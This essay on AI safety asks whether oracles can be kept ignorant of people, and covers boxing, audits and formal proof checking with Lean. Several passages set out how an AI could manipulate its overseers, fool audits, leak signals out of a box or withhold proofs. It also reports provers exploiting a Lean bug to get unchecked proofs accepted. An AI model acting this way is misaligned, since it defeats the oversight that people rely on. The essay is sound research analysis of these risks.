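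The river forecast would lose a little accuracy, which seems tolerable, but people affect many other things too. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses the title term for any design that keeps an AI from modelling some part of reality, or restricts it to a certain class of models there. He notes that most facts are connected to many others, and that nobody had investigated how to build such a limit to last. An AI that can rewrite itself would have to want to keep the limit, even though removing it would improve its predictions.

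The other kind of genie can't improve itself, and its builders know every algorithm it uses. They have deliberately given it little ability to model humans. People approve each new subject before the AI may think about it, and they don't approve the subject of manipulating programmers. This design seems easier to understand but very laborious. Arbital considers an AI that tries to set up a new model of some human matter every second, with a person checking each one. If each check took a minute, sixty people would have to be checking at all times.

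Both versions leave the AI unable to answer many questions, including the finance ministry's question about a sales tax. Yudkowsky also concedes that the cap would rule out some obvious ways of making progress on AI safety, because an AI that can't study minds can't do much to help work out what people value.

### The exception for what the programmers mean

A genie that knew nothing about its programmers' intentions would take their commands literally, so Yudkowsky allows a possible exception. The AI might have a more sophisticated model of some of the programmers' intentions, but "still not one good enough to psychologically manipulate the programmers". This assumes that an AI can understand the programmers well enough to avoid taking their commands literally, but not well enough to manipulate them. Step 3 of the dilemma denies, or nearly denies, that such a level of understanding exists.

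The café model gives some reason to think this level exists. The barista's calculation used two kinds of knowledge about people: what someone with a given purpose is likely to say, and how someone is likely to react to a given answer. Working out the purpose requires only the first kind. So an AI could know how programmers phrase their wishes without knowing how they respond to what it tells them. The seller in the tablet example couldn't have operated under this restriction, because it couldn't have predicted that a bare "yes" sells more tablets than a warning.

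This works best when a programmer types one command and the AI carries it out. In a conversation, the AI needs some of the same knowledge to understand the programmer as it would to influence them. Suppose the AI asks whether the programmer wants a tunnel or a bridge, and the programmer replies, "The tunnel, I suppose." To judge how much the programmer really wants a tunnel, the AI has to know how far its own wording influenced the reply. With that knowledge, it could also choose its wording to get a particular reply. Without it, the AI can't take care to avoid influencing the programmer, and it may mistake a preference it accidentally created for a firm wish.

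Human error causes a related problem. People's actions alone never show what they want, because any action is consistent with the person having wanted exactly that result. An interpreter also needs some assumption about how people make mistakes. A single number for random mistakes was enough for the puzzle assistant in the last section, but programmers' mistakes often aren't random. A programmer who asks for the shortest route for a railway line may have forgotten that this route runs through a cemetery. To recognise that as an oversight, the AI must have some idea of what programmers tend to overlook.

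That knowledge is useful to a manipulator. An AI at the third level of Arbital's hierarchy gives its users a list of the results that it expects and they don't. A hostile AI could use the same comparison to find the side effects that nobody will notice until it is too late. The two lists are the same, so I can't see how a builder would give an AI one and not the other.

One way round this is to let the AI use its model of intentions only as an alarm. According to Arbital, a system that guesses what users mean is less likely to go wrong if it only flags doubtful plans and other methods generate them. Yudkowsky later included a similar idea in a list of safety principles in a piece of fiction, which a reader reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. There, separate components answer yes-or-no safety questions and may be somewhat more powerful than the components that build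 solutions, but their answers must not influence the solutions. If the planner could keep revising a plan until the alarm stopped, it would in effect be searching for plans that get past the alarm.

This arrangement suits a genie better than an oracle. A genie mainly produces things like bridges or molecules, which it can design without thinking about anyone's reactions, whereas an oracle produces explanations, which it has to choose with a reader in mind. The same list of principles describes an AI that explains an incomprehensible plan by sending whatever text will put the operators into a state defined as "understanding", and calls this an obvious danger. It recommends that the AI think in concepts close to the operators' own, so that they can inspect the plan directly. That would help an oracle too, if its builders could manage it.

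A moderately good model of intentions can also be dangerous, because users stop checking an AI that is nearly always right about what they mean. Arbital calls this the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency". An interpreter that is right 99% of the time still misreads one request in a hundred, which is often enough to hurt people who no longer check. The entry contrasts this with 99.999999%, or one mistake in a hundred million.

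So a middle level probably exists for single commands about physical things. It gets narrower when the AI has to hold a conversation, catch its users' oversights or explain itself, and a useful oracle would have to do all three.

### Christiano's objection

A commenter on Yudkowsky's entry argued that the idea is unlikely to matter. An archived copy of Arbital gives the commenter's name as Paul Christiano, a researcher known for proposals to train AI systems with human feedback. He could imagine the concept becoming relevant one day, but didn't think it worth attention until people ran out of urgent things to think about.

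Part of his reason was that he would be shocked if people accepted the cap's "massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. He thought they would do so only if they were extremely well coordinated and every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. This prediction has held up well so far, since the leading companies train their general-purpose systems on vast amounts of human writing.

Christiano also doubted that the cap makes the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its builders can more or less control but that causes trouble once it starts thinking about people. He called such a failure a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably do harm in some other way. He assumed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, would agree.

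This seems right about an AI that is looking for ways to harm its users, since ignorance of psychology wouldn't stop it from designing a dangerous machine. It is less convincing about the AI that prefers easy instructions. That AI has an ordinary mistake in its objective, and the harm this does depends on how good the AI is at persuading people. A cap could limit the harm while the builders look for the mistake. They would still have to find it, though, and a cap that hid the symptoms might make them slower to look.

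### A transit system for a new city

A different argument for keeping an AI ignorant of people concerns the humans who check its work. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI imagine using an AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The builders aren't sure that the AI is safe, so they first run it on invented data for an imaginary city, and then on stranger data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments, measurements and other evidence. The builders must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

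Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far we can trust a design that looks good depends on whether the AI that produced it models humans. If it doesn't, the design probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the design may look good because the AI has modelled what its judges approve of. Being good and looking good to the judges overlap a great deal, but when they differ, the judges will favour the design that looks better, because they can only test a design by looking at it. The essay compares this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The higher the mark, the less it shows about how well the student knows the subject.

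An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and judges approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the judges, they might approve only 10% of its bad designs. The probability that an approved design is good is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the AI knows the judges so well that they approve 90% of its bad designs too, that probability falls to 50%, the same as before the judges reviewed the design. With a cap that held the approval rate for bad designs to 30%, it would be 75%.

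The argument holds only if a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, a condition Kumar and Garrabrant state. This seems plausible for a transit system, whose faults may take years to appear, but much less so for a bridge that engineers can test with heavy lorries. An AI that fully captured people's preferences also wouldn't fool them, because they prefer not to be fooled. But relying on this means trusting the AI to have learned that preference correctly, when the audit was supposed to protect the judges if it hadn't.

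An AI's ignorance of its judges doesn't completely protect an audit. When the builders reject a design, they change the system and try again, which slowly selects for systems whose faults the judges miss. Suppose an AI produces only bad designs, each with a 10% chance of approval. If the builders keep trying until one passes, the chance that they accept a bad design within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside an AI that models its judges, because such an AI can search through far more designs than the builders will ever see.

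### What "close in design space" means

Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that human modelling is very close to manipulation in design space comes from their discussion of bugs. Design space contains all the systems that someone might build, with similar systems near each other. Builders will probably end up with a slightly different system from the one they intended, because they made a programming error or misunderstood their own theory, so they would like every nearby system to be safe. A system that uses an accurate model of people to help them is near one that uses the same model to find the mistakes they make and the loopholes they overlook. A system that knows only about tunnels and timetables is further from that manipulative system.

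The essay applies the same reasoning to an AI's goals. If a programming error makes the AI pursue the opposite of its intended objective, an objective about abstract puzzles is better than one about human welfare. Outsiders could also pressure an AI that represents what people care about by threatening those things. Kumar and Garrabrant add that modelling humans makes an AI more likely to create simulated people who can suffer, or parts with their own aims, though they think it raises the chance of such parts only slightly.

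These arguments show that helpful and manipulative systems share a component, which is a reason to expect that a small error could turn one into the other. The size of the error needed depends on how the system is built. In the tablet example, changing the value function was enough.

### The difficulties they concede

Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim their arguments are decisive, and they admit it is hard to see what to do with an AI that doesn't model humans. Even with a machine that could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom, it wouldn't be obvious how to make the future go well. Garrabrant later suggested that their essay had failed to persuade more people because it offered no workable alternative, and he had none to give when they asked.

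Knowledge of people is also hard to keep out of an AI. A transit system is for people, so a description of the task contains facts about them, such as how far they will walk to a station. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from text and video, but they don't expect the difference to be absolute. They also accept that modelling people may be the best way to do some tasks, because some of the abilities we want to automate are human abilities.

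Kumar and Garrabrant's most important concession for an oracle comes in their discussion of "Do What I Mean". Written specifications are fragile because people nearly always leave out something they care about, so researchers have responded by specifying tasks less directly and leaving the machine to work out the details. Kumar and Garrabrant say it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans. Without such a machine, people would have to do all the interpreting themselves, and they tend to leave things out. Their claim is step 2 of the dilemma, though they would have liked it to be false.

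Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that builders should decide early whether modelling people is a good idea, and then do it either very well or not at all. That leaves little room for Yudkowsky's exception, which calls for a model of intentions that is good but not too good. But they don't argue directly against a middle level, and their own transit example gives some support to one, because knowing how far people will walk to a station doesn't help an AI much in fooling a planning committee.

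### How much an AI must know to do what people want

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed in an online reply to the essay that independent audits are valuable and that manipulation is easier for a system that models people. His main objection was that the audit checks whether the AI acted in accordance with human preferences. If it did, it must have had information about those preferences, which is already a human model to some degree. An AI that knew nothing about what people want could pass the audit only by luck.

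Counting bits makes the argument clearer. Suppose a transit design consists of 300 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2^300 possible designs, and the city would be happy with 2^100 of them. A design picked at random would have a one in 2^200 chance of being acceptable, so the AI needs 200 bits of information to narrow the possibilities down to the acceptable designs. The AI ends up with those bits whether people put them into the specification or it has to get them from somewhere else.

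This shows that the AI must know something about people, but the 200 bits needn't all be about them. "Carry 40,000 passengers an hour, and let no tunnel flood" is a short instruction that rules out most designs, and working out which ones takes engineering. The facts about what people want from trains could fit on a page, and the AI could learn little from them about what frightens people or when they stop paying attention. So Shah's argument works against an AI with no model of humans, but not against one with a small model.

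Shah also thought that losing an independent audit matters far less than getting the AI's training right. The invented numbers can illustrate this too. If knowing more about people raises the share of good designs from 50% to 80%, and the judges approve 90% of the good designs and 30% of the bad ones, then an approved design has a 92% chance of being good (0.72/(0.72 + 0.06)), slightly higher than the 90% for the AI that knew nothing about its judges. Whether ignorance helps depends on how much understanding people improves the AI's designs and how much it improves the AI's ability to hide faults.

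He was less impressed by the rest of the essay. He didn't expect anyone to build a powerful optimiser, insert a mathematical description of human values and then be unable to correct it, so he wasn't very worried about a sign error. He thought the argument about threats undermined itself, because threats to human welfare can influence only an AI that cares about human welfare, and he would rather have that AI than one that doesn't care. He wanted critics of human models to argue in full how much difference avoiding such models would make.

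### Telling the two apart

Garrabrant and Shah discussed their disagreement in a recorded conversation in February 2021. By then Garrabrant had changed his mind about why closeness matters. He still thought a system that models people might turn into one that manipulates them, but he now worried mainly that an overseer who looks inside the system couldn't tell which kind it was. He said that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a machine thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a machine that models humans legitimately from one that models them in order to manipulate them.

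This is a better argument than the one about bugs, because it explains why someone might ban a whole class of harmless thoughts. Overseers need a line they can recognise, with everything dangerous on one side and enough useful work on the other, even if some harmless behaviour falls on the dangerous side. "Think only about transistors" might be such a line, while "Think about people, but only in order to help them" probably isn't, since there is no sharp boundary between good communication and persuasion. Yudkowsky's exception has the same weakness, because even if a model of intentions could be too weak for manipulation, the builders would have to recognise when it had become too strong.

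Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general. He preferred to think of human modelling as a scale, say from 0 to 10. He argued that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task, not on where its feedback comes from. A system trained to do physics learns mostly about physics even if humans grade its work, while a system for sales and marketing learns about people whoever grades it. For a physics oracle, human graders would then be a fairly minor source of the knowledge about people that designers worry about.

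Garrabrant got him to qualify this. Many safety proposals have people judge how an AI reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Results in physics can be nearly independent of human nature, but a judgement about whether some reasoning is sound depends on how humans reason, and the AI will learn about that too. Shah accepted the point and said that he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. He guessed that for a physics system such feedback might multiply the information about humans by ten, while for a marketing system it might add 1%. (He said that he had made up the ten.)

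Overseers therefore have to choose between two risks. Grading the AI's reasoning teaches it about them, but if they grade only the results, the AI has to develop its own way of reasoning through something like evolution, and may end up thinking in ways that nobody can follow. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk is greater, but he argued that they differ in kind and that the second path deserved more work because researchers had neglected it. Shah thought the path with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

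He also doubted that an AI would stay ignorant of humans. He mostly accepted that a scientific AI somewhat smarter than humans would be safer if it didn't know about them, because it couldn't plan a successful betrayal. But he argued that a far more intelligent system with its own goals would have reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it, and might learn very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on the method forever.

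Garrabrant compared checking that an AI isn't modelling people to building a credit-scoring system that ignores race. The builders train a second program, an adversary, to guess an applicant's race from the system's internal calculations, and then train the system until the adversary fails. A comment on a post that Christiano published later that year explains that this is harder for knowledge of humanity, because the test works only if the adversary needs the system's calculations to find the answer. Applicants differ in race, so the adversary has to look at the calculations each time. But there is only one human species, so an adversary that has learned what humans are like can answer questions about them without looking inside the AI. If the builders keep the adversary too weak to learn this, the AI may be able to hide its knowledge of humans in a form the adversary can't decode.

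The test should work better for the model of the questioner, because questioners differ. An adversary could try to guess from the oracle's calculations whether the person asking is anxious, elderly or in debt, and the builders could train the oracle until the adversary failed. Someone could then check the cap. The oracle would keep what it knows about people in general, which is enough for some manipulation, but it would be less able to tailor its approach to each person.

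### Honest answers and predicted answers

Christiano's June 2021 post considers hiding information about humans for a different purpose. He wanted to train an AI to answer questions honestly, and he worried that it would instead learn to predict what a human would say. Suppose a city trains an oracle to report on its tunnels, and staff grade the answers by watching a camera. If staff ask whether a tunnel is dry, an honest oracle answers using everything it knows about the water, while one that predicts humans reports what staff watching the camera would believe. The two agree whenever the camera shows what is happening. If water is collecting behind the tunnel's lining, where the camera can't see it, the honest oracle answers "no" and the other answers "yes".

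The staff would mark the honest answer wrong. Even if they removed every question they might get wrong themselves, both oracles would get the same grades on the rest, and the result of training would depend on which oracle was easier to learn. An honest oracle has to translate its own description of the tunnel into human terms such as "dry", while an oracle that predicts the staff's answers needs a model of the staff. If the AI already has such a model for some other reason, it can reuse it, and predicting people may then be easier than translating.

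Suppose, using invented numbers, that learning the translation takes 1,000 units of effort, learning a model of humans takes 10,000, and connecting that model to the questions takes another 100. An AI that starts with no knowledge of humans will learn to be honest, because 1,000 is less than 10,100. If the AI already has the full human model, it will learn to predict the staff instead, which takes only 100. Hiding information about humans is an attempt to keep the AI in the first situation.

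Christiano didn't think it would work well. Some information always leaks, since anyone who studies a tunnel can learn something about the people who built it and the concepts they use. In the example, honesty would still be easier for the AI than predicting people if it picked up half of the human model, but not if it picked up 95%, which would bring the figure for predicting people down to 600. He thought moderate leaks might be harmless, but he would be quite uncomfortable with the situation. He also objected that this is "security through obscurity", because safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out.

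His other objection applies even if nothing leaks. An AI can give the staff's answers without a ready-made model of human psychology if it learns to infer how the staff picture the world from what they observe. It can learn this from the training questions. After thousands of graded answers about tunnels, it has seen which camera images go with "dry" and which with "flooded", and it can infer what a person would believe on seeing a new one. This would still happen if the builders removed every book about psychology from the training data, because the questions and approved answers contain information about how people see the world. Christiano concluded that he would rather look for methods that work even when the AI has a good model of humans.

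## A prover that accepts only formal questions

In Christiano's example, the oracle could learn about people from its training questions, because people had written those questions in their own terms. A more drastic design accepts only questions that users write in a formal language, whose rules fix exactly what every symbol means. The oracle then has nothing to interpret, so it shouldn't need a model of people.

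Yudkowsky sketched the extreme version in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an oracle, and Bob, who keeps finding ways it could go wrong.

### From a chamber on the Moon to one bit

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its builders can give it a stable goal of doing nothing else. An AI that can only talk is also less useful for averting a disaster than one that can act. If people ask the oracle for the code of a genie, the oracle is as useful as a genie but no safer.

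Alice adds precautions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob suspects that the AI could influence the radio waves through the currents in its own transistors, so she runs it inside three layers of simulation and doesn't tell it about the hardware. He points out that it can still manipulate the people who read its answers. She says they won't tell it about humans either, but he says it could deduce a lot from its own code. She then limits each answer to a few bits, and when Bob objects that its timing can also carry a message, she controls the timing.

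Bob now asks which questions would be useful. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of its trouble with AI. The answer is only one bit, but nobody can check it, and a hostile oracle could name the policy that leads to a hostile AI later.

Alice's last design removes the need for trust. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI outputs a proof of it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most ordinary mathematics. A verifier checks the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and is then destroyed with thermite. Nobody reads the proof itself. Bob agrees that this might work but says that "unfortunately it's now useless".

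Alice protests that they could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says that his field, the theory of safe AI, would be perhaps a month further ahead if it had always had the box, because most of the work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well, and Bob answers that this would again give it a rich output channel, with many ways to influence how people design the next AI.

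### What the AI can still do with one bit

The question about policies and the question about a theorem both get a one-bit answer, but only the first can get a wrong "yes". If the verifier works and the axioms are consistent, the verifier will not return a 1 for an invalid proof, however cunning the AI is. The AI can still withhold a proof it has found.

Suppose people submit 20 theorems and the AI can prove three of them. A 0 means only that no valid proof arrived, so the other 17 answers will be 0 whatever the AI does. It can choose only whether to hand over each of the three proofs, which gives it 2^3, or eight, possible patterns of answers, compared with about a million for 20 unchecked yes-or-no answers. If users read a 0 as "false", the AI can mislead them by withholding a proof.

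This matters more when people use the box to find things. A commenter on the dialogue notes that the box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values for a formula's variables that make the formula true. Another comment gives a way to extract a solution one bit at a time, by asking whether any solution starts with 1, or with 0, and so on. If the variables describe a machine, people can get its blueprint by asking enough questions.

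Suppose a formula has two solutions, 011 and 110. The user asks for a proof that some solution starts with 0. If the AI supplies it, further questions lead to 011. If the AI withholds it and the user takes that as a "no", they lead to 110, so the AI has chosen the solution without the user noticing. A stricter user would demand a proof that no solution starts with 0 before accepting a "no". No such proof exists, so the AI could hold up the search but couldn't direct this user to 110.

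### What a proof checker guarantees

Verifiers of this kind exist, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. A user writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel is only a couple of thousand lines long, according to *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, part of a university course. The proof can come from any source, however unreliable, because the kernel checks it from scratch.

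Lean's logic isn't quite the set theory in the dialogue, but the difference hardly matters for the oracle's purposes. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result that standard set theory can be translated into the kind of logic Lean uses, and that a version of that logic can be translated into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

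A theorem that passes still depends on more than the kernel. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives four questions to ask about an AI's Lean proof. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the claim in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Is the theorem at the end of it really the one in question? And could the proof depend on a bug in Lean?

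In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one command report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The researchers expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find any loophole that raises their reward. So an AI that has no human to persuade may still find ways to get invalid proofs past the checker.

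A tool called comparator, which is close to Alice's verifier but without the thermite, guards against this. According to Lean's reference manual, the user writes the theorem in a trusted environment, and comparator builds the AI's proof inside a sandbox, exports it as inert data, and checks it outside the sandbox. A pass guarantees that the proof establishes the user's own statement, uses only the axioms the user permitted, and passes the kernel's checks. This guarantee depends on assumptions listed on the tool's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, including that the sandbox has no holes and the kernel is correct.

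### The dialogue's example comes true

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a function closely connected with the prime numbers equals zero. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof against Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem exactly matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)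 reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that no paper came with the code and that the proof is nearly unreadable. Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but had very little idea why. A one-bit oracle could have given them almost everything they had that day except the proof itself. Rubinstein has used AI models to draft a 265-page guide to the proof, which would have been impossible if the verifier had destroyed it. So far, the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen unproved statements in classical terms.

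The one-bit oracle does worse when a question is slightly wrong. In August, a member of staff asked Claude in plain words to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), which calls this an unintended byproduct. A one-bit oracle would have returned 0, and nobody would have learned about the better bound.

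OpenAI's release of October 6 shows the same limitation. Its 722 papers took the company's models an average of three hours per result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% came with some Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but Xena found that the accompanying code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. An oracle that had to supply a formal proof of the whole conjecture might have returned 0, and it would not have reported the corollary unless someone had asked for it. But it would also have blocked all of the release's errors. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

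Proofs about software suit the oracle better. Suppose people want to know that no input can crash a library, which is code that many programs share. Most want only that assurance and wouldn't read the proof. But if the library has a bug, the oracle returns 0, which doesn't show where the bug is. Users could extract a crashing input bit by bit, as in the SAT example, but an input of 8,000 bytes would take at least 64,000 questions, and they would still have to write the patch.

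### Was Bob right?

By "useless" Bob meant useless for getting the world safely through the arrival of powerful AI. He never denied that the box could prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof of it doesn't refute him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction to the proof. Yudkowsky was worried about the method, because whatever makes AI very good at things people can test should also make it good at improving AI. The verifier does nothing about this danger. It controls what people learn from the box's answers, but they also learn that such a box is possible and roughly how to build it.

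Calling such a prover "useless" seems too strong when it can prove things about software, though it is fair to call it much less useful than an oracle that explains itself. Bob argued that people rarely know which theorem they want. That may be true of research on the theory of AI, but a programmer can often name one, such as "no input makes this program read memory it shouldn't". There are a great many programs, and a proof about one of them is valuable even if nobody understands it. Secure software probably won't decide how the arrival of powerful AI turns out, but it would make the world's computers harder for an AI, or anyone else, to break into.

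None of the mathematical results came from a machine with no information about people. Claude is a general language model trained on human text. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) mentions a geometry problem that OpenAI solved in May with a model the company described as general-purpose. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that Alpöge had guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

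Even a specialised prover can contain a surprising amount of information about mathematicians. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built to reason in Lean, found formal solutions to eight problems from a well-known list of open questions in group theory. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) reports that Aristotle tended to give up on open problems. The researchers got round this partly by rewording a problem so that Aristotle couldn't recognise it as open. Whether a problem is open depends on what people have proved, so a 0 from such a system might mean only that it had learned from people that the problem was hard.

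If the verifier is sound, this knowledge does little harm in Alice's design. An AI that understands people perfectly has no better chance of getting a false theorem past the kernel than one that knows nothing about them. The design gets its safety from the checker and the narrow channel, so the builders don't have to keep the AI ignorant of people, which the previous section showed is very difficult. But current practice keeps the checker without the narrow channel. Claude offered to write up its August findings as a paper, and mathematicians read what these systems write because they want to understand the results.

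### Someone has to write the statement

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check the statement against what anyone meant. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. With a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides of the equation are 0.

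People would soon notice that mistake, because no one could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are worse, because they can go unnoticed. The *Lecture 6* notes turn "every prime greater than 2 is odd" into a theorem about any prime p that equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is true only because it applies to no numbers. It still compiles, and Lean accepts the proof.

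A faithful formalisation of the Riemann hypothesis, one that expresses what people meant, was easy to get because experts had already written and vetted the statement in Mathlib. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit his proof. Many important statements aren't in the library. According to Xena, one attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The statement of a recently formalised theorem that classifies all finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He writes that the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that an AI proved it. The proof is decent evidence against errors that would make the statement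 false, but not against errors that would make it trivially true.

Even statements that researchers have used for years contain errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 versions of five sets of Lean problems that AI developers use to grade their provers, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings and certified the defect in 398 cases, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that no object satisfies a theorem's assumptions. Several versions share problems, so these aren't all separate mistakes. Some of the errors come from Lean's conventions, under which 2/0 equals 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 too.

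### How often machines mistranslate

Few people can write Lean, so an AI often writes the statement as well as the proof. Axios reports, for instance, that researchers give the company Axiom's prover a problem in plain language, and it translates the problem itself. The oracle then has to interpret the question again.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how well language models do this. They had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two other language models each gave it at least nine out of ten for faithfulness. They then had rejected translations reviewed to find out which were really wrong.

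| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Rejections that were real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

Humans did the review for GPT-5.2 with tools, and AI models did it for the others. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models, and nobody reviewed the translations it accepted from them, so their full error rate is unknown. These two models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Still, translation has clearly improved a great deal in about a year. Nearly all the remaining objections came from mistakes by the judge or from defective textbook statements.

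This improvement makes checking harder. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of a system's translations are bad, the reviewer correctly rejects 27% of all translations and wrongly rejects 7%, so 79% of the rejections are justified. If only 1% are bad, the figures are 0.9% and 9.9%, and about 8% of the rejections are justified. People who see eleven false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore the reviewer.

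Some errors arise when a model revises a statement to make it compile. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages and try again, with no other tools, the number of accepted translations rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and failed the test for faithfulness also rose, from 9 to 76, because some of the model's changes altered the meaning.

*LeanSide* (2026) reports a related problem in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. This was partly because it repaired small errors to make steps compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. The system may therefore tell a student that an incorrect step is fine when it has checked a different one.

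A translator that repairs a flawed statement is like a ticket clerk who hears a slip of the tongue and sells the right ticket, which we welcome. Whether the translator should repair a statement depends on whether the person wants an answer to a similar question that makes sense or wants to know if their claim is true as stated. The wording doesn't show which, so even in mathematics a translator sometimes needs to know why someone is asking.

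The translator needs only fairly harmless knowledge about people, though. Knowing that people exclude zero when they state Fermat's theorem, or that a student wants to hear about errors, gives it little insight into what frightens anyone or when they stop paying attention. Faithful formalisation of mathematics seems to take only a limited model of people, which is some evidence for the middle level that Yudkowsky hoped for. The danger is that a translator that also knew which mistakes its reviewers overlook could choose a statement that looks right but isn't, and the kernel would then certify it.

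### A question whose author nobody could ask

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of open problems, and a public website collects them. In one of them, number 728, he asks about whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, although a + b exceeds n by more than some multiple of the logarithm of n. (The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one, so 4! is 24.)

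Taken literally, a question like this can have a worthless answer. If b is allowed to equal n, then a + b − n is a, and both expressions equal a!n!, so the first divides the second. With n = 10, b = 10 and a = 5, both are 5! × 10!. This gives as many solutions as anyone likes but reveals nothing about factorials. Mathematicians can tell that Erdős didn't want this answer only because they know what sort of thing mathematicians find interesting.

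On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had produced a proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the website's statement of the problem was vague at the time and that it was unclear what Erdős had intended. The proof settled one version, but nobody could say whether it was the right one. Lean could confirm only that the proof was valid, so the people who follow the website had to work out what Erdős had probably meant. They now regard the problem as fully resolved, and as the first on the site that an AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

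*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Erdős problem 138 remains open because only a variant, which Erdős also posed, has been settled. In the group-theory project, Aristotle usually wrote the correct statement. When it didn't, the cause was generally a term with several possible definitions, and it chose an unintended definition or mixed several together. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that proving an encoded or weakened statement doesn't by itself settle the conjecture people had in mind.

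### Letting the user choose the reading

When the questioner is available, the system can ask what they mean. Research on databases has taken this approach furthest. Databases take queries in a formal language, usually SQL, and many systems now translate English into it. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) presents one that shows users the possible readings of their request and lets them choose.

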